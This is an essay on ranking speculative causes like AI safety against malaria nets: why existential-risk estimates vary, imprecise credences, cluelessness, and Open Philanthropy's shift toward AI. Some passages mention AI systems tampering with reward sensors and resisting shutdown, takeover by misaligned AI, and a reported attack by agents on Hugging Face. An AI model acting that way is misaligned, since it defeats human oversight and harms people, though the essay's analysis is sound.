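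They deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low. They think anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify the numbers, since a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using such forecasts. Their objection about legitimacy therefore doesn't apply to a foundation choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, though the foundation still has to decide how far to trust the numbers.

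One reader commented that the uncertainty affects arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but that is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

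### Why the answers differ so much

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows how AI experts answered a question about the chance of extinction in the next five years. The answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, so the highest was ten billion times the lowest.

Estimates of existential risk are hard to trust partly because a probability has no natural lower limit above zero. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out 20 billion, and can be fairly sure that it is more than 10,000. Someone guessing the chance of extinction has no similar limits to keep the guess from being far too high or far too low.

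Even large datasets are of limited help in estimating extinction risk. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years, and the number of deaths per attack follows a clear power law. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives about a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because it extrapolates seven orders of magnitude beyond data that cover only three. A slight downward bend in the curve would lower the estimate a thousandfold or more. There are far fewer deaths from AI to count, and they would be weak evidence about future systems.

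Estimates of existential risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median estimate for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians must be far from the true probability.

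An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Someone replied that even a thousandfold drop would transform the estimates. Another commenter suspected that the examples, more than the switch to odds, had lowered people's answers, and suggested repeating the test with both likely and unlikely events. Until someone does this with experts, it will be hard to know how much of their 3% comes from being asked for a percentage.

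titotal also describes a mistake that looks like modesty. He imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because being 99% sure that it won't happen would seem arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Not knowing much about an event isn't a reason to give it at least a 5% chance. But ignorance isn't a reason to give an event a tiny probability either, unless there is some background rate to fall back on.

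Other errors can make estimates too high or too low. Films about killer robots may make an AI takeover easier to imagine and so seem more likely, while a habit of assuming that life will go on as normal may lead people to dismiss it. Errors also multiply when an estimate has many steps. A respected thinker's first guess can spread through a community until 5% sounds moderate simply because everyone has heard it.

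### From risks people can check to risks they can't

In a series of blog posts about exaggerated risks, Thorstad argues that estimates can be inflated by orders of magnitude and sometimes have very little evidence behind them. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which the debate moves from dangers that outsiders can check, such as asteroids, to dangers they can't.

Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. He gives engineered pandemics about 1 in 30 and AI 1 in 10. He also gives "unforeseen" risks from human activity about 1 in 30, which means he considers dangers that nobody has identified over 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

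This pattern doesn't show that the high estimates are wrong. Humanity has survived natural risks for a very long time, so they must be small, but we have no such record with new technology. And if Garfinkel's argument about slot machines is right, concern will persist wherever the danger is hardest to study, even if nobody is biased. But Thorstad is right that a community that moves from one danger to another as each becomes easier to check may never find out that its methods overestimate risk.

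AI may eventually provide a test of whether the worry depends on ignorance. If it does, estimates should tend to fall as people learn more about AI systems. AI researchers' estimates have risen slightly since 2023, but researchers have learned mostly about how capable the systems are and much less about whether people would lose control of them. Thorstad says that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be extremely frightening on many moral views, including his own, but he disputes the evidence for such figures.

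### Reasons for stating a number anyway

A funding decision still depends on the size of a risk when the funder declines to estimate it. Suppose a funder counts only people now alive and thinks that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If it chooses malaria nets because they save more lives, it is acting as though the risk were below about 0.3%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is just above that threshold. A funder may have other reasons for its choice, such as a dislike of ambiguous probabilities, so the choice doesn't always reveal how large it thinks the risk is.

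titotal quotes a blunter version of this defence, that making a decision with a made-up number can be better than making up the decision. Someone guessing Tanzania's population at least reveals what they can rule out. He accepts that such estimates are unavoidable for existential risk, but thinks that they are so uncertain that they confuse people more than they inform them.

Rough numbers can also help people see where they disagree. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" prompted MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, to ask whether the category covered only systems that seize power or also included deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of control. MichaelA also doubted Ord's statement that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which he thought too precise for the subject.

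Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because people can score them and see who forecasts well. Definitions still cause problems. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in FRI's 2025 panel, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. These forecasts differ widely, but they can be checked within the forecasters' careers.

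### What the estimates mean for a billion dollars

The comparison with malaria nets requires an assumption about how much of the total risk a given amount of money can avert. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of it. The table applies that share to a range of risk estimates and adds a column for a share of 0.1%. It counts only the 8 billion people alive now and treats every estimate as the chance that all of them die, which overstates the harm when an estimate also includes the chance of disempowerment.

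| Total AI risk | Lives saved if $1 billion removes 1% of it | Lives saved if it removes 0.1% | Share needed to match the nets' 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million (public, asked for odds) | 3 | Fewer than 1 | Impossible |
| 0.12% (sceptics in FRI's follow-up) | 96,000 | 9,600 | 2.6% |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 304,000 | 30,400 | 0.8% |
| 3% (XPT AI experts) | 2.4 million | 240,000 | 0.1% |
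| 10% (Ord, and AI researchers in 2024) | 8 million | 800,000 | 0.03% |
| 20% (worried group in FRI's follow-up) | 16 million | 1.6 million | 0.016% |

If the guessed share is 1%, AI safety beats nets on both the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. If it is 0.1%, AI safety loses on the superforecasters' median and roughly ties on the experts'. A tenfold error in the share therefore matters about as much as the whole disagreement between the two groups.

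The share of the risk that can be avoided may also depend on the total risk. Some people give a high estimate because they think the problem is nearly impossible to solve. If nine-tenths of a 10% risk is beyond anyone's control, and $1 billion removes 1% of the rest, the money saves an expected 800,000 lives. If all of a 0.38% risk is avoidable, the same money saves 304,000. So although the two risk estimates differ by a factor of 26, the number of lives saved differs by less than a factor of three.

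A low estimate may already include the effects of safety work. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers gave the example of an asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The risk of extinction is close to zero only because of the deflection mission, so the low estimate is no reason to cancel it. AI is harder to assess because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it is unclear what "no safety work" would mean. A funder needs to know how much the risk would fall if it spent another billion dollars, and none of the estimates in these tables measures that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using reciprocal scoring to judge forecasts of how much particular measures would reduce a risk, which would be closer to what a funder needs.

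## Ranking causes without precise probabilities

A funder may see no good reason to choose any particular figure for the risk of extinction from AI, from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. A funder who uses shrinkage must still settle on one number. Some philosophers think the evidence may be too weak to support any single number, and that the funder's beliefs should reflect this.

Their alternative is an *imprecise credence*, a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions. Each function assigns a probability to every relevant claim and fits the evidence. On this view, the evidence doesn't single out one function as the right one, so the funder isn't wondering which it is.

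Each probability function in the set gives every option an expected value. The rule called *maximality* permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function.

Suppose the funder's set covers every extinction risk from 0.38% to 3%, and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would certainly remove 1% of the risk. Counting only people now alive, the expected number of lives saved is between 304,000 and 2.4 million. On every function, this is more than the 250,000 that malaria nets would save, so maximality rules out the nets even though the credence is imprecise. If the share of risk removed could be anything from 0.1% to 1%, the low end falls to 30,400 lives. AI safety then saves more lives on some functions and nets save more on others, so maximality permits both.

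### Incomparable causes are not equal

As a simpler example of how this affects a ranking, suppose a speculative intervention's expected value ranges from −2 to +5 across the set of probability functions, while a grounded one's is 1 under every function.

| Option | Pessimistic function | Middle function | Optimistic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speculative intervention | −2 | 2 | 5 |
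| Speculative intervention plus a sure 0.1 | −1.9 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Grounded intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the choice is between the speculative intervention and doing nothing, maximality rules out neither. Adding a small sure benefit of 0.1 to the intervention doesn't change that, because it is still worse than doing nothing on the pessimistic function. Philosophers call this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*. If the two options had been equally good, any added benefit would have made the intervention better, but here the benefit would have to be larger than 2 to rule out doing nothing.

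The improved intervention still beats the original because it is better by 0.1 on every function. Comparing only their ranges would miss this, since the ranges overlap almost completely.

The grounded intervention beats doing nothing on every function, but neither it nor the speculative intervention beats the other. A list from best to worst can't represent this, because ranking the two as equal would wrongly imply that a small improvement to either would make it the better choice. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that an intervention that is certain to beat doing nothing may still not be preferable to one that is not certain to do so.

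He draws a similar conclusion about doing research first. Suppose a funder would choose the speculative intervention without research, but the grounded one after it. The research then replaces something worth between −2 and 5 with a sure 1, which isn't better on every function. He admits this example is oversimplified.

Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability function being considered. If an intervention's expected value relative to doing nothing ranged from −0.001 to 1 million, the rule would still permit doing nothing. Slight evidence that raised the lower end of the range to 0.001 would make doing nothing impermissible.

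Other rules avoid the veto but have their own problems. Choosing the option with the best worst case favours the grounded intervention, whose worst case is 1 rather than −2, but it would also favour doing nothing over the gamble on 1 million. Comparing the midpoints of the ranges favours the speculative intervention, at 1.5 against 1, but the order of midpoints can depend on things that neither option affects. If grant A is worth 4, 0 and 0 on three functions and grant B is worth 1 on each, A has the higher midpoint, 2 against 1. Adding the value of a distant galaxy, which is 0, −10 and 10 on the same functions, gives totals of 4, −10 and 10 for A and 1, −9 and 11 for B. B then has the higher midpoint, 1 against 0.

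Incomparability can also lead someone into a bad series of trades. They might swap the improved speculative intervention for doing nothing, and then swap that for the original intervention. Maximality permits each swap on its own, but the two together leave them 0.1 worse off on every function. DiGiovanni (2026) replies in *Cluelessness* that this objection assumes a principle about sequences of choices, roughly that only the options still available should matter. Someone who rejects the principle can take into account what they gave up and refuse the second swap.

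### Simple and complex cluelessness

The case for such wide ranges starts with the unpredictable effects of ordinary acts. Delaying a driver by a minute could change who meets whom, and so who exists centuries later. The philosopher James Lenman argued that nearly everyone is clueless about the overall consequences of what they do, which is a serious objection to judging acts by their consequences.

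Greaves (2016), in a paper also called *Cluelessness*, replied that cases like the driver's are harmless. Nobody has any more reason to expect the delay to cause a disaster than to prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel in expectation. She calls this *simple* cluelessness. An online *summary of cluelessness by hilary greaves* gives her three conditions for the *complex* kind:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of another.
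2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

The possibilities no longer cancel out, because there are reasons on each side and nothing shows that those reasons are equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would make even the simple cases a problem.

Andreas Mogensen argues that ordinary charitable giving raises the complex problem. Bed nets save children's lives, but the children's survival also affects population and economic growth, which could raise or lower existential risk. If the credences about these effects are imprecise enough, maximality doesn't require anyone to prefer giving nets to not giving, even though the lives saved are a sure gain like the 0.1 in the table.

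The long-term effects needn't be large to matter. If there could be 10^14 future lives, raising the risk of extinction by 1 in 400 million would cancel the benefit of spending a billion dollars on bed nets, and lowering it by the same amount would double that benefit. A cause can therefore have good evidence for its measured effects and still be incomparable with doing nothing once its later effects are counted.

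### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni adds another source of imprecision, which he calls *unawareness*. People can't list all the ways the future might go, and the possibilities they do list are vague. "Misaligned superintelligence takes over" could mean that the system turns everything within reach into paperclips, or that it leaves humans 1% of what it can reach. Given that hypothesis, one reasonable probability function might assign 80% to the first future and 20% to the second, while another might do the reverse. If the first future is worth 0 and the second 1, the expected value of the hypothesis ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

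Possibilities that nobody has considered are even harder to value. People tend to notice what interests them or what their friends discuss, and those who want to act may more easily think of reasons why acting would help. The known possibilities are therefore a biased sample, and DiGiovanni sees no way to tell the overall direction of the bias.

DiGiovanni sets out the whole argument in three premises:

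1. To prefer one act to another for its total consequences, a person must in some sense expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If the person understands the consequences too coarsely, they have no basis for expecting this.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

If all three are true, concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to choose AI safety over bed nets, or to choose either over doing nothing. Other reasons remain, such as honesty and compassion.

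DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that unknown effects should cancel because nobody knows which way they point. He argues that each newly discovered effect is evidence about those still undiscovered, so the undiscovered effects can't stay perfectly balanced. When a commenter said that people should simply update on that evidence, he replied that it points in several directions and that the overall update is unclear.

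Richard Ngo objects that people also have only rough models of ordinary decisions, yet nobody thinks they are clueless there. DiGiovanni thinks people understand everyday decisions much better than larger questions and get them right more often. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the value of science and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. That example is a good reason for caution about plans for the far future, but it is weaker support for the third premise, which concerns every pair of acts, including a careful plan and a reckless one.

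### AI safety work that might do harm

DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. It could make an AI takeover less likely, but it could also speed up AI development, make companies complacent or draw people away from more useful research. It might also worsen a race that ends in a war with new weapons. Campaigning for the welfare of AI systems could prevent terrible mistreatment, but it could also help dangerous systems win human sympathy and take power.

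He models the outcome as one of four futures, in which rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or something else prevails. To calculate the value of AI control, he multiplies the change it makes to each future's probability by that future's value, then adds the results. He then varies the inputs in three pairs of cases.

| What differs | Assumption that favours AI control | Net value | Assumption that counts against it | Net value |
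|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans, with rogue AI's worth 0.7 | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Chance that rogue AI prevails | Falls by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points, and "something else" becomes less likely | −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from rogue AI go | All to benevolent humans | +0.0010 | Mostly to "something else", worth −0.2 | −0.0003 |

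In the first pair, the net value turns negative once the future under benevolent humans is worth less than about 1.42, which is still twice as good as the one under rogue AI. The result therefore doesn't depend on the odd idea that the human future might be worse than the AI one. In both versions, AI control lowers the probability of rogue AI by two percentage points, but only one of those points goes to benevolent humans and nearly all the rest goes to futures worth nothing. If both points went to benevolent humans, AI control would be worthwhile whenever their future was the better one.

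DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The table shows that the sign changes if the ranges are this wide, but his opponents dispute whether they should be. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable set contains a function on which AI safety saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, or 10,000 per billion dollars. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly understate the chance that the work backfires.

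Some of the disagreement disappears for a funder who counts only people now alive. DiGiovanni's ranges allow for the possibility that alien civilisations would settle space if humans didn't, and this funder can ignore that possibility. Complacent companies and a faster race would still matter to this funder.

### Effects that become unpredictable with time

Amanda Askell and Sven Neth give another reason to concentrate on near-term effects, one that doesn't depend on imprecise credences. They argue that an act's effects become harder to predict further into the future, partly because chaotic systems magnify small uncertainties. They call this *epistemic diffusion*. Even a funder whose credences are all precise would then expect the difference between two acts' effects to shrink over time.

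In a simple model, society is in either a good or a bad state and has a 10% chance of switching each century. A grant that makes the good state one percentage point more likely in this century makes it 0.8 points more likely in the next, 0.64 in the one after and about 0.1 after ten centuries. Even over an endless future, the total benefit is only five times the benefit in the first century.

Extinction doesn't fit this model, because nobody can switch back from it. Askell and Neth's argument therefore counts more against trying to improve distant institutions than against preventing extinction. But the value of preventing extinction still depends on whether the future would be good, and that may be just as hard to predict.

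The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) takes this doubt further, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' forecasts of political events five years ahead were close to chance. Estimates of the value of survival assume that people will have good lives for 100 million years or more. The preprint argues that someone with no information about the distant future should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future would then be zero, and the only value of preventing extinction would be saving the people who would otherwise have died.

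If future lives are assumed to be as likely to be bad as good, the future has an expected value of zero, which would put AI safety behind bed nets on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds. A funder with imprecise credences wouldn't reach this ranking, because having no idea whether the future is good isn't the same as valuing it at exactly zero. The assumption is also debatable. People usually try to make their own lives go well, so failing to forecast elections doesn't show that bad lives are as likely as good ones.

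### Whether one favourable model is enough

Chappell replies to cluelessness by extending his argument that one credible high-stakes model is enough. Someone might give some credence to models on which the far future is unpredictable, and some to models on which things like good government and avoiding nuclear war tend to help. He thinks the first group doesn't affect the decision, because it favours neither side, and that very few credible models imply that such things tend to do harm.

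This reply works if cluelessness means an expected value of zero. If a funder has 99% credence in a model that gives the speculative intervention a value of 0 and 1% in one that gives it 10, the average is 0.1, so the funder should act. DiGiovanni accepts that the reply may succeed against Askell and Neth's kind of argument. But if the first model gives a range from −2 to +5, the average runs from −1.88 to +5.05. The favourable model adds a mild sweetening, but the range still includes negative values, so maximality still permits doing nothing.

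The whole range would rise above zero only if the intervention's value under the favourable model were above 198. Chappell could argue that the stakes are that high. But a longer and more populous future also makes an accidental increase in extinction risk worse, so higher stakes may also widen the range.

Gregory Lewis similarly argues that people's guesses about which acts are better need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following, and that people's records of guessing well on hard geopolitical questions suggest they are. DiGiovanni replies that these records are only weak evidence about guesses that concern the whole future, and that it is unclear how to weigh this evidence against the biases in what people notice.

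### Setting aside the unclear effects

*Bracketing* means ignoring the effects one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. Jesse Clifton has proposed a version in which effects a person can't weigh give them no reason either way. Unlike Chappell, he doesn't claim that these effects are worth zero in expectation. A funder who sets aside the distant effects of bed nets still has a clear reason to buy the nets, because they save children now. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who accepts this reasoning should arguably favour near-term causes.

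AI safety narrowly ranks above nets if a funder is confident that $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.38% risk of takeover in the next few decades, because the funder can then count the present lives it would save. If the funder can't tell whether the work makes such a takeover more or less likely, they must set that effect aside too and should choose nets.

DiGiovanni objects that a funder can sort the effects in more than one way. They could keep the lives saved by nets and bracket everything else, which favours the nets. They could also keep one plausible route by which the nets might make extinction more likely, preventing a vast number of future lives, and bracket everything else, which counts against the nets. Most people would find the first choice more natural, but bracketing needs a principle that explains why.

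### Acceptable results across many models

*Robust satisficing* starts from a standard for an acceptable result and favours the option that meets it on the widest range of models. The funder doesn't need to say how probable each model is. In the billion-dollar comparison, four estimates of AI risk (0.12%, 0.38%, 3% and 10%) and two guesses about the share removed (1% and 0.1%) give eight models. Counting only present lives and leaving out the indirect effects of both causes, the recommendation depends on the standard:

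| Lives that $1 billion must save | Models on which nets succeed | Models on which AI safety succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 1 million | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The lower standard favours the grounded cause, which reliably does a moderate amount of good, while the higher standard favours AI safety, the speculative cause, because only AI safety could meet it. A funder therefore needs a reason for choosing a standard other than that it gives the ranking they wanted.

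Counting models also implicitly weights them. If the funder split the 10% estimate into five slightly different models, AI safety would meet the lower standard more often, even though nobody had learned anything new. DiGiovanni objects to simple decision rules in general, including the heuristics that Thorstad and Mogensen have proposed for clueless people. He argues that someone who wants the best total consequences still needs a reason to think that following the rule leads to them. A foundation that only wants to avoid wasting its money could adopt the lower standard without answering this objection, and it would choose the nets.

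## How funders, advisers and governments rank uncertain risks

Funders have had to rank causes while these questions were still open. Holden Karnofsky's change of mind about AI risk is an unusually well-documented case, because he published his reasons for turning down an AI charity and, four years later, for making AI a priority.

### A charity that GiveWell declined to recommend

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity focused on Yudkowsky's worry that a superhuman AI would have the wrong goals. In a GiveWell (2010) blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that he didn't consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it, and Karnofsky answered in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

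The Institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals reasonably compatible with what people want. Karnofsky thought that switching on an AI designed this way would still carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. A mistake in the goals, their formal statement or the system's picture of the world would be enough to cause one, and nobody could run a trial first.

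He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't act on the result. Karnofsky called software like this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out whatever it calculates to be best. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought such a tool could help people solve the safety problem. He had found almost nothing from the Institute explaining why AI would have to be an agent.

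His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect on extinction risk, and that any effect would be harmful because the work encouraged people to build agents.

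Karnofsky didn't claim to have proved any of this. He thought the Institute had stated its arguments too vaguely for anyone to refute. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones it had not yet answered clearly in writing.

The rest of the review concerned the organisation. Karnofsky put a lot of weight on its staff's competence because the Institute wasn't repeating a method that had worked before. He saw few impressive endorsements or achievements, and little effort to test its ideas against measurable goals. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

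The Institute's supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the Institute's most prominent figures rejected it too. He still called reducing the risk of global catastrophes "relatively high-potential", and suggested that donors who cared about it could set money aside until better organisations appeared.

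### What changed between 2012 and 2016

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). The most important change was in how he interpreted experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important would have experts, and that AI researchers who ignored the Institute probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and came to think that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons for dismissing it.

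The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tested Karnofsky's assumption that strong hidden objections existed. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference on AI risk then persuaded him that the strong hidden objections didn't exist.

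Technical progress also weakened Karnofsky's objection about tools. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. Modern systems were much harder to inspect than he had expected.

| | Karnofsky's view in 2012 | His view in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Vague, with no good answer to the point about tools | A similar message, better stated, and the point about tools looked weaker |
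| Forecasts | Unclear whether advanced AI was near enough to matter | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years |
| Experts | Their silence suggested strong objections | Their silence suggested that few had considered the question |
| Opportunities | One charity with a poor record | Technical problems to work on and a research field to build |

All four changed, but Karnofsky says the change in how he read the experts influenced him most. Learning that an objection doesn't exist removes a reason for doubt but adds no support. Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence in a risk and thinks experts are five times as likely to be silent if the risk is unreal as if it is real. The experts' silence lowers that person's credence to about 2%. If they then learn that the silence meant nothing, their credence should return to 10%, and any further rise needs new evidence. Karnofsky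 had some from progress in machine learning, and Russell's agreement perhaps counts as a little more.

Karnofsky also wondered whether his social circle had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought this was a relatively minor factor.

### The decision to prioritise AI

Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Its forecasts were about *transformative AI*, which Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

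Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes the case using the usual three tests. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least 1% "with high robustness", meaning that he expected new information to change the first figure more easily than the second. Few published estimates include this much detail about how firm they are. He gave no figure for the risk of a catastrophic accident. He thought it probably wasn't high overall, since people would take precautions, but could still be high enough to matter a great deal.

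He considered the problem neglected because most AI researchers weren't working on it and, apart from Elon Musk, he knew of no large private funder focused on it. His main reservation had long been tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and current research could be irrelevant by then. He changed his mind partly because of the chance that it would arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers had described problems they could start on. One was that a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then avoid being switched off. He also thought that even if early research failed, funding it would increase the number of people who understood the subject.

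Before deciding, Open Philanthropy asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, looking especially for critics, and 25 agreed. Strong sceptics were rarer than Karnofsky had expected, and most of the researchers who had an opinion broadly supported the plan. This is weak evidence, because most of the 25 hadn't thought much about the risks, and several prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, and he also worried that publicity about AI risk could lead to premature regulation.

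The commitment was mainly senior staff time, because he saw few projects ready to use large grants. He described it as a risk worth taking and planned a review after about a year.

One aim of the decision was to build a field, and there is now some evidence on that. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Redwood Research was one of two key outside organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) helped to start Redwood and still funds it. The grants therefore helped to create expertise that a leading AI company wanted in an emergency. It is much harder to establish whether they have made a catastrophe less likely.

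### Splitting the budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority but kept part of its budget for other causes. It adopted *worldview diversification*, putting substantial money behind each of several plausible worldviews. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, moral values and how to handle uncertainty that together favour one kind of giving.

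His main example compares helping people with helping chickens. At the time, GiveWell estimated that malaria nets saved a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen then has two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Hardly any view of how much hens matter makes the two causes equally good. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, 100 times as much if the person's year matters 100 times more, and no good if hens can't suffer in a way that matters.

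A funder who maximised expected value would pick the cause with the highest expected stakes. Karnofsky takes this option seriously because Open Philanthropy, which doesn't face an investor's risk of bankruptcy, can accept a high chance of achieving nothing. A funder following this approach would choose a worldview that looked 10,000 times better than the others even if it had only a 1% chance of being right.

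One of his arguments for splitting the money is that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. An even split then achieves 14 units, while putting everything behind the best worldview achieves only 10.

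This argument fails when one worldview is much better than the others. On the same assumptions, giving everything to the best worldview beats an even split once it is more than nine times as good as each of the others, though an uneven split beats both. If the rule about returns holds at every scale, the ideal share is about 53% for a worldview that is five times as good and 99.95% for one that is 1,000 times as good. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI safety beat nets by a factor of 40 trillion, so diminishing returns alone would leave almost nothing for nets. Karnofsky accepts that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh the argument, but he doesn't believe such leads exist. Applying something like cluster thinking, he regards the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value.

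His other main argument treats worldviews as people with different values who must make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will fund everyone's best opportunities before spending more on their own. By the rule about returns, the rich person would then achieve about half as much for their own cause as they could have. Everyone else would gain far more, so each person has a reason to agree.

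The approach also has practical benefits. A funder with staff in several fields can move money quickly if its views change, as Karnofsky's had. It can also learn more about its own judgement from ten long shots than from one. He didn't recommend the approach to individuals giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, whose donations are too small to exhaust the best opportunities in any cause.

### How the shares are set

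In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for dividing its money among causes. It funded each cause until the returns seemed to fall sharply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Where it could, it compared grants with giving cash to poor people. Otherwise, staff asked questions such as whether a grant would substantially strengthen the field.

By early 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was dividing its money by worldview. An update from the organisation distinguished a "long-termist" worldview, which judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future, from a "near-termist, human-centric" one. The organisation found this hard, and its *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* warned that the work could take many years.

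The current version, in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an "animal-inclusive" view. Coefficient Giving generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one overall. It believes their stakes may not be comparable on a common scale, and calls this view controversial. It still doesn't claim to have a precise formula for dividing the money, and accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard.

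Dividing money among worldviews by credibility limits how much goes to a cause that ranks first only on a speculative one. Suppose a funder finds such a worldview 20% credible. If the stakes are astronomical, maximising expected value gives its favoured cause the whole budget, while splitting by credibility gives it 20%. If a critic then persuades the funder that the worldview is only 10% credible, the cause still gets the whole budget under expected value maximisation but loses half its money under the split. A funder who splits by credibility therefore has more reason to care how strong the arguments are.

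The split also means that grants compete mainly within their own worldview. A grant for AI safety has to look better than one for preventing pandemics, but it is never compared directly with malaria nets. This keeps astronomical estimates of the value of AI safety from drawing money away from nets, and it means AI safety grants don't need evidence from trials that couldn't be run.

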